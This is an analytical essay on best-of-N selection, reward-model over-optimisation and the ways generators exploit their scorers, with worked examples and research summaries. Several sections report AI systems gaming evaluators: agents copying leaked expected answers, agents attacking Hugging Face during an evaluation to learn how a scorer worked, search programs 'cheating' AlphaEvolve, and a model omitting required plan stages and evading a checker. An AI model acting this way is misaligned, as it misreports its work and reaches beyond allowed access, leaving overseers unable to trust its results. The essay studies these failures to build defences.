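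De la Chica Rodriguez and Martí-González nevertheless conclude that each part is individually necessary. The evidence for the check on wording supports this only weakly, because the rise of 0.035 is smaller than the baseline figure's standard deviation of 0.04. For the hidden seed, the predicted measure barely moved, and the paper instead cites a small fall in the information in deferrals, from 0.766 to 0.745. Removing the option to defer changed the outcome for three of 60 files, and some loss was likely by definition, because deferring is one of only two ways to flag a file.

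The researchers never switched off the full set of hard gates, the one part that clearly made a difference. They also give no accuracy figures for the four changed systems, so it is unknown whether CEFL contributed to the rise from 42.2% to 90.9%. The results support using fixed rules for clear-cut cases, but they do not show that CEFL is necessary. The researchers note that they tested one family of models on an artificial set of cases, and that they chose the mix of clear and ambiguous cases themselves.

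### Later versions and the released code

The group's earlier related paper, *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), describes a small feasibility study in which six decision modules evaluated six technical proposals under different voting rules. The system accepted fewer proposals when each module had more veto power.

In *Selection as Power*, from March 2026, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz let the scoring and the reducer learn from results but kept CEFL fixed, so that learning could not shrink the pool. The system chose among seven agents over 250 rounds, and a perfect evaluator marked each result as right or wrong. The probability of choosing the favourite agent rose to 1.00 in fraud detection and 0.985 in payment monitoring without limits on learning, and still reached 0.942 and 0.950 with them. In the business reviews, it was 0.442 with or without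 limits.

The system gives one agent about 19 out of 20 tasks, which leaves few for the other six, though the researchers describe this as preserving diversity. A simpler method that ranked agents by a fixed total score, without learning, earned a higher average reward in all three areas, though it relied heavily on one agent from the start. Real evaluators make mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that learning from those mistakes could lead the system to give most tasks to an agent that the evaluator overrates.

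The follow-up paper also outlines a version that may change its own rules within fixed limits. In preliminary trials, half of the proposed changes were rejected for exceeding the limits, and none of the adopted ones broke a rule. The researchers say this version needs a separate study with at least 50 rounds of changes.

Santander released mech-gov-framework and other AI software as open source in June 2026, Open Source For You reported. The newsletter article *Banco Santander's Open Stack* describes the package differently from the research paper. The paper's three versions of the system are a text policy, fixed mechanisms, and fixed mechanisms that can change, while the article's are three levels of human control, from advice only to automatic action. The article also says the model commits to its decision in advance, while the paper says the system commits to a random seed. The code is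 a better source than either description for which model writes the three candidates.

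## How selection magnifies errors in the score

Every imperfect scorer rates some candidates too high and others too low. When the program picks the candidate with the highest score, an overrated candidate beats an underrated one of the same quality. The winner's score therefore tends to be too high, even if the scorer is right on average and the generator has no information about it. If the program picked at random instead, the errors would roughly cancel out over many tasks. Khalaf and colleagues compare this effect of selection to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

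Sampling more candidates can improve the result even when it inflates the winner's score. Suppose the quality of candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds random errors that follow the same curve. The winner's score is on average 2.0 above the mean with eight candidates and 3.5 above it with 100. In both cases half of that is real quality, so sampling more improves the result half as much as the scores suggest.

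Quality falls only when overrated candidates are common among the highest scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using its choices between pairs of answers. When they used a small model to pick the best of N answers, with N up to 60,000, the large model's rating of the winner first rose with N and then fell. This is *over-optimisation*, which means selecting so hard on a proxy score that true quality falls while the score rises.

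### One bad solution in a hundred

Suppose a generator writes solutions to a math problem. Of these, 30% are correct and score 0.9, and 69% are wrong and score 0.1. The remaining 1% are wrong in a way that the scorer rewards, and score 1.0.

One of these overrated solutions wins whenever the pool contains one. A correct solution wins if the pool contains no overrated solution and at least one correct one. The chance of no overrated solution in N independent samples is 0.99^N. From this we subtract the chance that all N are low-scoring, which is 0.69^N:

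$$\Pr(\text{correct winner}) = 0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

| N | Correct winner | Low-scoring winner | Overrated winner | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.35 |
| 8 | 87% | 5% | 8% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.89 |
| 30 | 74% | 0% | 26% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 0.96 |

The first few samples help a lot because they make it likely that the pool contains a correct solution. By N = 10 it nearly always does, so further samples mainly add chances to draw an overrated solution. From N = 120 onwards, the program does worse than it would by releasing the first solution unscored. The winning score keeps rising, so an operator who tracks only that score would not notice the decline.

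With a better scorer, success falls less after its peak, but the peak barely moves. If only 0.1% of solutions are overrated, success peaks at 98% with 16 samples and is still 90% with 100.

### When more samples start to hurt

Khalaf and colleagues put this in general form. Rank all the outputs the generator might write by score, and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the average true quality of the outputs at position u. Best-of-N picks position u with density Nu^(N−1), as in the calculation of the divergence bound, so the winner's expected quality is

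$$f(N)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

This assumes that the samples are independent, that the scorer stays fixed, and that quality has upper and lower limits. The main theorem states that f then has at most one turning point, so quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose candidates are acceptable only if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The success rate climbs to 61% at N = 3, drops to about 5% near N = 45, and climbs again towards 100%, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if average quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, as in the mathematics problem example.

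Where quality rises and then falls, Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the *hacking threshold*. It is the N that solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

For the mathematics problem, this reduces to 0.99^N ln 0.99 = 0.69^N ln 0.69, which gives N = 10.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues measure how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal method. They also assume independent samples, with a true quality between 0 and R. The scorer's typical error on the generator's ordinary outputs is ε, as in their limit on all sampling methods. The last quantity, C, describes how rarely the generator writes what the ideal method would return. If the ideal is a single response that the generator writes with probability p, C is 1/p. Once N is large enough compared with C, the shortfall is at most a constant multiple of

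$$\frac{R\,C\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term covers the risk that the pool lacks a good candidate, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term covers the scorer's mistakes. Selection can make any output at most N times as likely as it was before. The average squared error among selected outputs is therefore at most N times its value before selection, ε², so the root-mean-square error is at most ε√N.

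Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 99% of outputs and wrong by the full 0-to-1 scale about the rest. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.1. With four samples, the winner's typical error can reach 0.2. With 100, it can reach 1.0, so the guarantee no longer rules out any error. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there are problems on which best-of-N does nearly this badly.

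Choosing N to balance the two terms gives the smallest guaranteed shortfall, but it is still proportional to about ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 leads to a shortfall of about 0.046 for best-of-N and 0.01 for the best method. Best-of-N does much better when the ideal method never has to make any output far more likely than the generator does. That is usually true of tasks where answers are either right or wrong, as long as right ones aren't too rare. With the right N, best-of-N is then close to optimal.

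### Reward models on real tasks

This fall occurs with learned reward models on standard benchmarks. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model, and chose among them with a reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder problems of MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

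The scorer matters more than the number of samples. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, another small model, answer each GSM8K question 8,192 times and kept the highest-scoring answer. With the reward model OASST as the scorer, accuracy was 5.6% lower than for a single answer. With ARMO-RM, a reward model five times as large, it was 13.1% higher.

Stronger generators may not avoid the problem. When Gao and colleagues used a generator five times as large, the larger model gained less from selection, but quality peaked after nearly the same amount of optimisation. They tested only two sizes, both very small by current standards.

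Khalaf and colleagues tested reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each and, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. With some scorers, true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. With others, it fell from the start, so the best policy was to pick an answer at random.

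More training data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a scorer that has learned from M comparisons. They assume that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and write p for the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain over an unselected answer is at most

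$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the generator. For best-of-N, K grows roughly as ln N. Sampling more therefore raises the limit only until the second quantity, which depends on the data, becomes the smaller one. It follows that the largest N worth using grows at most roughly in proportion to pM. The attainable gain grows far more slowly, since 500 times as much data raises the square root of ln M by only about 40%.

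Their experiments fit this pattern. The researchers trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then found the best N up to 8,192 for each scorer on 128 new prompts. For the smallest scorer, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so this result barely distinguishes the two, but growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57.1%. With the larger scorers and accurate labels, the square root fitted significantly better than ln M. No one has yet tested whether human preferences follow the same curve.

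### Missing test cases set a ceiling

All of this evidence comes from learned reward models, which can score a wrong answer above every right one. Executable tests usually fail by giving a wrong program the same score as a correct one, because no test covers the case that the wrong program mishandles.

Suppose a share c of the generator's programs are correct and pass every test, a share w are wrong and also pass, and the rest fail. If the program breaks ties at random and returns no winner when nothing passes, then

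$$\Pr(\text{correct winner})=\frac{c}{c+w}\left(1-(1-c-w)^N\right)$$

With the earlier figures of 30% and 1%, the success rate rises to 97% and stays there. The error that ruined best-of-100 under the reward model now only keeps the rate from going higher.

The ceiling on the success rate is low when correct programs are rare. If 0.1% of programs are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, the success rate cannot exceed about 9%, however many programs are sampled. If the generator cannot solve the task, every extra sample raises the chance of releasing a wrong program. With one sample, the system would abstain 99% of the time, but the chance of a wrong release rises to 8% with eight samples and 63% with 100.

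A system that handles many tasks can therefore release a larger share of wrong programs as N grows, even though the ratio of right to wrong passes on each task stays the same. Take one easy task with c = 30% and one hard task with c = 0.1%, both with w = 1%. With one sample per task, about 6% of released programs are wrong. With 100 samples per task, 38% are wrong, because the hard task then leads to a release about two-thirds of the time, and ten out of eleven of those releases are wrong.

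The size of w in practice is hard to measure. METR found that maintainers would merge only about half of the passing patches. If that proportion were the same for every task, the ceiling would be near 50%, but some of the patches were rejected only for poor style, so this figure overstates w. Counting failures on added tests also overstates w, because those tests reject some correct programs. Neither measure comes from winners of large pools, where the example suggests that the share of wrong programs would be higher.

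When tests are the scorer, the quality of the selected program can also rise and then fall as the pool grows, as it does with a reward model. This happens when a faulty test rejects correct programs, so that a wrong one passes the most tests, or when a softer criterion such as speed breaks ties. If the rule picks the fastest program that passes, one that skips a difficult case the tests don't cover may beat every correct program in the pool.

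### Capping N

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling before the threshold, which also saves computation, but the threshold is hard to find. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds it by numerically solving the threshold equation, using a sample of candidates that have both a proxy score and a trusted rating. The trusted ratings may come from people or from a model too expensive to use every time, and the operator needs them only once for each pair of generator and scorer.

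A single cap on N rarely suits every task. The best N is 10 in the mathematics example, but 239 for a harder problem where 1% of solutions are correct and 0.1% are overrated. A cap of 10 gives success rates of 88% on the first problem and 9% on the second, while a cap of 239 gives 9% and 72%. Huang and colleagues warn that the threshold for an individual prompt may be impossible to know.

### Softer selection

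A selection rule can favour high scores without always taking the highest. In *Soft Best-of-N*, candidate i is chosen with probability proportional to e^(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is its score. At λ = 0 the rule picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. If a pool of 100 solutions to the mathematics problem contains 30 correct, one overrated and 69 low-scoring, ordinary best-of-N always returns the overrated solution. The soft rule with λ = 10 returns a correct one 92% of the time.

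Khalaf and colleagues tested the rule on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They used an artificial measure of quality that matched the score except among the highest-scoring answers, where quality fell as the score rose. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N when N was about 50 or more.

Huang and colleagues propose a rule with a stronger guarantee, *inference-time pessimism*. The program calculates a cut-off from the scores in the pool and a setting β. The rule is designed to select only candidates above the cut-off, each with a probability proportional to its margin above it. In the same pool of 100, setting β to 0.2 puts the cut-off at 0.26, and the rule returns a correct solution 96% of the time. With a well-chosen β, the rule's worst-case shortfall is within a constant factor of the best any method can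 achieve. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

The choice of β still matters, though. In that pool, β = 0.01 gives the scores too much weight and returns a correct solution 87% of the time, while the rate falls to 63% at β = 0.5 because the scores then get too little weight. The ideal β depends on the scorer's error and on how rare good answers are, and an operator seldom knows either.

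On GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, the rule helped most with OASST, a weak scorer, where it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With ARMO-RM it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-N's 13.1%, although the difference is within the margin of error. On the harder MATH problems, however, the rule made almost no difference with OASST and helped most with ARMO-RM, raising the gain from 21.7% to 26.7%. All these comparisons favour the new rule, because the researchers chose the best β for it but did not choose the best N for best-of-N.

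Both rules lose some quality when the highest-scoring candidate is the best one. They also choose at random, so they need a seed that neither the generator nor the operator can influence.

### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

Reward models make their worst mistakes on answers unlike their training data, and a large pool contains more such answers. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of the generator's ordinary answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they use the size of the error as the penalty. Training the network requires no labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the original score.

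The table shows accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The network was trained only on GSM8K, but the penalty helped on all three benchmarks. It did not remove over-optimisation entirely, because accuracy on GSM8K was still 1.5 percentage points below its peak. On the two harder benchmarks, the program did best when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model at all, a result due more to the weakness of the reward model than to the penalty.

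Part of the gain may come from demoting solutions that lack the answer format the prompt required. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution also lacked the required format, so a format check would have removed it without a second network.

The penalty also reduces originality, because a brilliant answer may differ as much from the generator's usual output as a bad one does. This is a serious drawback for people who use selection to limit a model's influence, since the penalty lowers the score of the rare proposal that names Halden, the supplier the model seldom mentions. Capping N and softening the selection rule do the same to a lesser degree, because they also keep the result closer to what the generator would have produced alone.

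### A second check held back from selection

A different kind of remedy is to leave one check out of the scorer and run it only on the winner. Selection does not inflate the result of this check the way it inflates the winning score, because the program did not use the check to choose.

Suppose a second check rejects half of the overrated solutions to the mathematics problem and none of the correct ones. About 5% of winners fail this check with 10 samples per task, and 32% fail with 100. The operator can tell from the rising failure rate that they are drawing too many samples, even without knowing which of the remaining winners are correct.

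If the program returns nothing when the winner fails the second check, best-of-100 gives a correct solution 37% of the time, a wrong one 32% of the time, and none otherwise. The check reduces the number of wrong solutions returned but adds no correct ones. If the program instead moves on to the next-highest candidate until one passes, the success rate rises to 61%. But the second check is then part of the selection, so the operator no longer has an independent measure of how often the winners are wrong.

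For the median function, the programmer could use eight of the ten tests to choose a version and the other two to check the winner. This would weaken the scorer, since eight tests separate the candidates less well than ten. The held-back tests must also cover different mistakes from the other eight. Version D reorders the caller's list but passes all ten tests, so it would pass any two that the programmer set aside.

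## What happens when the model can learn or reach the scorer

A flaw in a fixed scorer does more harm when the generator can adapt to it. This can happen if the operator sends scores back to the generator between rounds or trains it on the winning candidates. If the scorer has to run the candidates, as it does with computer code, a candidate may also affect how it is tested.

### Two rounds with the same ten tests

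Suppose the programmer wants a better median function and adds a second round. Version D won the first round with 10 out of 10, although its sorting line reorders the caller's list. The program puts D into the prompt and asks for four improved versions. Most of them will probably keep that line, because the model is editing code that already works. Only D had this flaw in the first round, but all four new versions may have it and still pass all ten tests.

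Every precaution within each round still holds. The program closed both pools before scoring them, the hashes match, and the tests never changed. But the second pool depends on the first winner, and therefore on the scorer:

$$w_1=r(P_1,f,s_1),\qquad P_2\sim g(\cdot\mid w_1),\qquad w_2=r(P_2,f,s_2)$$

Here g(· | w₁) is the generator with the first winner in its prompt. Freezing P₂ prevents later changes to the pool but doesn't remove w₁'s influence on what the generator wrote.

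People use feedback because it also leads to better answers. If the program had sent version B back and reported that it crashed on an empty list, the model could have fixed the crash with one line, and the result would have been better than D.

Feedback can make rare outputs far more likely. Suppose an output requires two unusual steps, and the generator takes each of them in 1% of calls, independently. A single call produces both steps 0.01% of the time, so a pool of 200 calls has about a 2% chance of containing such an output. Split the 200 calls into two rounds of 100, and suppose the first step alone is enough to win round one. It appears in the first pool 63% of the time. If every candidate in round two then builds on it, the second step also appears 63% of the time, which gives a 40% chance of getting both. The calculation is the same whether the two steps lead to a better algorithm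 or to a flaw in the scorer. The limit Np still applies within each round, but once the first step has won round one, p for the complete output rises from 0.01% to 1%.

### Searches that run for thousands of rounds

Evolutionary program search repeats this loop many times. FunSearch, described in *Nature* in January 2024, was an early system of this kind, and Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs; a language model varies them and an automatic evaluator scores them (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database that supplies the next prompts, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

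*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on eight tasks and found that the most successful ones made frequent small improvements, staying close to programs that already scored well. A purchasing system that worked this way would probably propose Halden, the rarely mentioned supplier, even less often in later rounds, unless Halden won early.

Flaws can spread in the same way. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and pass its flaw to the rest of the population. The system it describes, Vesper, has a separate AI agent inspect each scored program and bars suspect ones from becoming parents. That may stop the spread, but it makes selection depend partly on a model's judgment again.

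Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, and an AI reviewer checked set-ups for known weaknesses before the search began. Even so, programs often raised the score without making progress on the problem. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The mathematicians usually responded by stopping the search, revising the experiment and starting again. The study gives no failure rate, but it shows that protecting the evaluator from changes was not enough to keep programs from exploiting it.

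### Training on the winners

AlphaEvolve's model has frozen weights, so clearing the prompt removes what it gained from earlier scores. Training a model on the scores instead stores those gains in its weights, where they can carry over to later tasks.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on its own attempts at a single problem. Each run had 50 training steps of 512 candidates each and cost about $500. An attempt with score R gets a weight proportional to e^(βR), where β sets how strongly high scores count. Soft Best-of-N uses the same weighting to choose an output, so each training step makes the model more likely to write what Soft Best-of-N would have chosen. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its original version.

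In a contest to write fast code for graphics chips, the method produced a program that took 1,161 microseconds on one chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. A short running time is close to what people want from such a program, as long as the scorer also checks the program's output. When the score is a worse proxy for what people want, training builds the scorer's errors into the generator. Liu (2026), in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, describes a similar effect called *evaluator preference coupling*, in which an agent that adapts to feedback takes on the evaluator's biases.

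The earlier mathematics problem shows how fast this can go wrong. There, 30% of solutions are correct, and 1% are wrong but get the highest score. Suppose that training on best-of-8 winners makes the generator reproduce exactly the mix of solutions that won. The winner of best-of-8 lies to the left of position u in the ranking with probability u⁸. After training, a single call does so too, and best-of-8 from the trained model gives

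$$(u^8)^8=u^{64}$$

The trained model with eight samples therefore behaves like the original with 64. A second round of training makes eight samples equivalent to 512.

| Generator | Overrated solutions per call | Correct winner with 8 samples | Equivalent N for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 87% | 8 |
| Trained once | 8% | 53% | 64 |
| Trained twice | 47% | 0.6% | 512 |

Real training copies the winners only approximately, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but not its speed. They still show that capping N does not limit over-optimisation if training carries the effect of selection from one round to the next. No round here used more than eight samples, which is below the best N of 10 for the original generator.

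Two systems from October 2026 train only part of the generator. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model learns to propose changes, and a larger model with fixed weights writes the solutions. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also trains the proposing model, which gave better results sooner than putting the scores in that model's prompt. It adds a critic because higher scores do not always mean better solutions. Keeping the larger model's weights fixed saves computation, but its output still depends on the scorer through the proposals it follows.

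### When a candidate runs beside its scorer

A scorer that runs code may let each candidate use files, memory or a network. If a candidate can access the answers or the scoring program, its score may no longer measure how well it performs the task.

The same risk arises when the scorer tests an AI agent that has tools. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes agents that reviewed contracts in a workspace that still held results from earlier evaluations. The agents found the expected answers in those results and scored 47 out of 47. Without the files and tools, the same set-up scored 68.1%. Across six sets of test cases, every run with access to old results scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

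Agents may also look for information about the scorer outside their workspace. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In a METR report on the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked.

### A plan that gains by leaving out a step

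A generator can also adapt to a scorer that it never touches. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, studied a fixed program that scores business plans written by a language model. A plan is a chain of stages, numbered from 0. Stage i costs cᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ, and completing the last stage brings a payoff V. The program works backwards from the payoff:

$$R_i=-c_i+p_iR_{i+1},\qquad R_n=V$$

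Rᵢ is the expected value of the plan from stage i onwards, and R₀ is the score. If somebody deletes stage k from the middle and joins the stages on either side, the score changes by

$$\Delta_k=\Big(\prod_{i<k}p_i\Big)\big[c_k+(1-p_k)R_{k+1}\big]$$

The product is the chance of reaching stage k. The bracketed terms are the cost that disappears and the value the plan no longer risks losing at that stage.

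For example, suppose a company must build a prototype (€1 million, 80% chance of success), get safety approval (€2 million, 50%) and launch the product (€4 million, 50%), and a successful launch is worth €40 million. The expected value is €16 million from the launch onwards, €6 million from the approval onwards and €3.8 million for the whole plan. If the plan omits the approval stage, which the company still needs, its score rises to €11.8 million. Of the €8 million gain, €1.6 million comes from leaving out the cost of approval and €6.4 million from leaving out the risk that approval is refused.

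Deletion can also lower the score. If the later stages are expected to lose money, removing an early chance of failure makes the plan more likely to reach them, which increases the expected loss.

Manchuliantsau tried all 57 possible deletions of a middle stage in 26 plans. Of these, 27 raised the score, including at least one in every plan. The formula predicted every change in score correctly, as expected, because it follows directly from the scoring rule.

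A language model then revised each plan five times to raise its score, with the score as its only feedback. It could add, merge or remove stages, but its instructions did not mention that removal could help. For 21 of the 26 plans, the model found a higher-scoring version that claimed progress without the work to support it, usually by the second revision. Only one plan got a higher-scoring version that included all the necessary work.

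Using a model judge instead did not solve the problem. The judge saw 26 pairs, each with an original plan and its shortened version. In every pair, it correctly identified the original as more complete but chose the shortened version as better.

Manchuliantsau's main repair, GATE, is a hard check. It lists each change that a plan claims, such as going from an unapproved to an approved product, and looks for a record of the work that brings the change about. If the record is missing, GATE gives no score and reports the gap. It refused all 26 shortened plans and none of the originals, but the originals passed partly by design, because the lists came from them.

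With GATE's reports as feedback, the model fixed 47 of 54 refused revisions on the next attempt. The number of plans with a higher-scoring version that included all the necessary work rose from 1 to 13. But ten revisions passed the check while still skipping a stage. A milder alternative, which removes the final payoff beyond a gap but still gives a score, worked poorly. The shortened plan still won in 18 of 26 pairs, because a plan that loses money can improve its score just by dropping costs.

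The experiments covered one scorer and one type of plan, and they did not test whether higher-scoring plans would succeed in business. Manchuliantsau is also developing a commercial version of the method. But the formula applies to any scorer that calculates value this way. More generally, any scorer that subtracts points for stated costs and risks has the same weakness unless it checks that the candidate has stated them all.

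### A gate that overrules the model judge

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, improves the written instructions of AI agents over many rounds. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change, and a third, the "Teacher", reviews the draft. A coordinating agent applies the change only if it also passes a deterministic gate, which the Teacher cannot overrule. To pass, the change must add at most one example, normally make at most two edits, not tell the agent to use outside tools, and keep the instructions in the required format. After applying a change, the coordinator runs the test cases again and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

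For larger sets of test cases, the coordinator also sets some aside at the start, and the models that propose and review changes never receive them. These cases stay fixed throughout the run, and the coordinator reads only their overall pass rate. In the largest set, with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi takes this as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19.

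Wahi also recommends planting a case whose official answer no honest analysis could produce, so that a perfect score suggests the answers have leaked. The idea came from an accident. One of the 47 contract cases required agents to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, and the agents that had read the answers did so.

Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds. In six of them, the gate and the Teacher had both accepted a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total seems too high, because it includes a change that, as Wahi says elsewhere, the system promoted and only a human audit caught. That change deleted a judge's scoring instructions but still improved the measured result, because the program replaced every unreadable rating with a 3. Wahi also did not compare the system with one that lacked the gate.

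Held-out cases protect against changes that fit only the visible cases, but not against changes that fit the scorer, since the same scorer marks both sets. In one of Wahi's examples, new instructions filled the agent's explanations with vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. The judge would probably have rewarded this on held-out cases too. In another example, a data error marked contracts with missing tax clauses as acceptable, and the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules to match. The deletion would also have passed a check on held-out cases with the same error.

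Some failures have no mechanical remedy in PROCTOR. A judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon in the same clause, and Wahi lists such mistakes in ranking harms as an open problem. PROCTOR also has a feedback loop, because the drafting model gets up to three attempts and keeps the Teacher's earlier objections in its context. A change that succeeds on the third attempt may just suit the Teacher better. The rule for reversing a change is deterministic, but model judges supply at least part of the pass rates it compares.

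### What the defences cost

The basic defence against interference is to isolate the scorer from the model. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve the software around AI agents, keeps the scorer, the test definitions and the count of attempts outside the sandbox where the model works. The model can read the validation results but cannot write to them. Stricter isolation would make the task harder, because the model needs those results to diagnose failures, and some tasks require web searches. Wahi found that removing tools made agents time out on four cases, because they were still instructed to open a file.

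A related defence limits what the generator may change. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which used models to improve computer systems, programs exploited the evaluator more often and more subtly when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could edit only selected parts. But good solutions may require a larger rewrite.

Held-out checks use up test cases. If the true pass rate is 70% and eight cases are held out, the standard error of the measured rate is 16 percentage points, so only very large changes are detectable. Held-out data can still give useful warnings. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), programs that AlphaEvolve found for monitoring a model improved less on test data than their results during the search suggested.

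Limiting feedback reduces what the generator can learn in each round. With eight median functions and ten tests, a full list of results carries up to 80 bits, the number of tests each function passed carries up to 28, and the winner's identity carries three. But fewer bits may only delay the problem, since Manchuliantsau's model needed just one or two scores to find the flaw in most plans. The rise from 1 to 13 properly improved plans under GATE suggests that less feedback also makes genuine repairs harder.

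The operator can avoid feedback by sampling candidates independently. This may sacrifice little performance on some tasks, because *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. One likely reason is that evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs and become very long.

Changing the scorer between runs removes flaws that the generator has adapted to and adds criteria for qualities that the old scorer missed. But the new scorer can be poorly chosen. *DecoEvo*, a method in which models improve both answers and marking criteria, selects criteria by checking whether they cover the requirements and distinguish good answers from bad ones. It does not select them by how well the current answers score, because that would favour criteria that are easy to satisfy.

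Each change also means that old and new scores can't be compared. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers found that their evaluator did not check whether a program had kept the permitted number of items in memory. They added the check, corrected the affected programs and reran them. After a second failure of this kind, they discarded the latest program of a long search and reported one from 191 rounds earlier.

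Updating the scorer only on dates set in advance prevents the generator's results from triggering a change at a convenient moment, but it leaves known flaws in place until the next date.

### Secret tests and public rules

Publishing a scorer lets outsiders find its mistakes and lets the generator meet its requirements. In Wahi's system, the shared instructions allowed up to four edits and three new examples per change, but the gate normally allowed only two edits and one example. The drafting model could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still have its change rejected, which seems to have happened twice. Wahi concludes that a gate's rules must be available to the components it governs, but does not publish the list of phrases the gate searches for, because the list would also show how to avoid them.

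Manchuliantsau's last experiment supports that caution. A model with full knowledge of the checker wrote both the plan and the records the checker relied on. It got past the checker on all six plans at the first revision, and kept getting past it after each of three attempts to strengthen it. Minimum costs for each claimed change did reduce the benefit of evasion. In the strongest version, the evasive plan outscored the honest one in three cases instead of six. The experiment had no comparison group that wrote the records without knowing the rules, so it does not show how much of the model's success came from that knowledge.

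Keeping the scorer secret is a weak defence on its own. The model that received only scores, and not the scoring rule, still found the flaw in 21 of 26 plans. Each score an operator releases reveals a little more about the scorer, and secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking it for errors or bias.

A workable compromise is to publish the requirements and keep the test cases secret for a limited time. For the median function, the programmer would announce that it must handle empty lists and leave the caller's list unchanged, but would withhold the ten lists used as tests. The programmer would commit to those tests by publishing a hash of the test file, made with a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents. An independent auditor could inspect the tests in confidence before the run. Outsiders have to trust the auditor until the programmer retires the tests. Anyone can then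 read them and rerun the selection, but the programmer has to write new tests for the next run.

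## What is gained and lost by keeping the model out of the choice

Freezing, isolating and auditing a scorer takes work that an operator could avoid by having a language model choose the output. The extra work is worthwhile on tasks where models choose badly or where a program can score outputs well.

### Favouritism or better answers

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing a judge's marks for its own answers with "gold" marks that stand for their actual quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs no gold marks. Four families of 2024 models answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge marked its own text; the closest it came was text from another model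 in its family.

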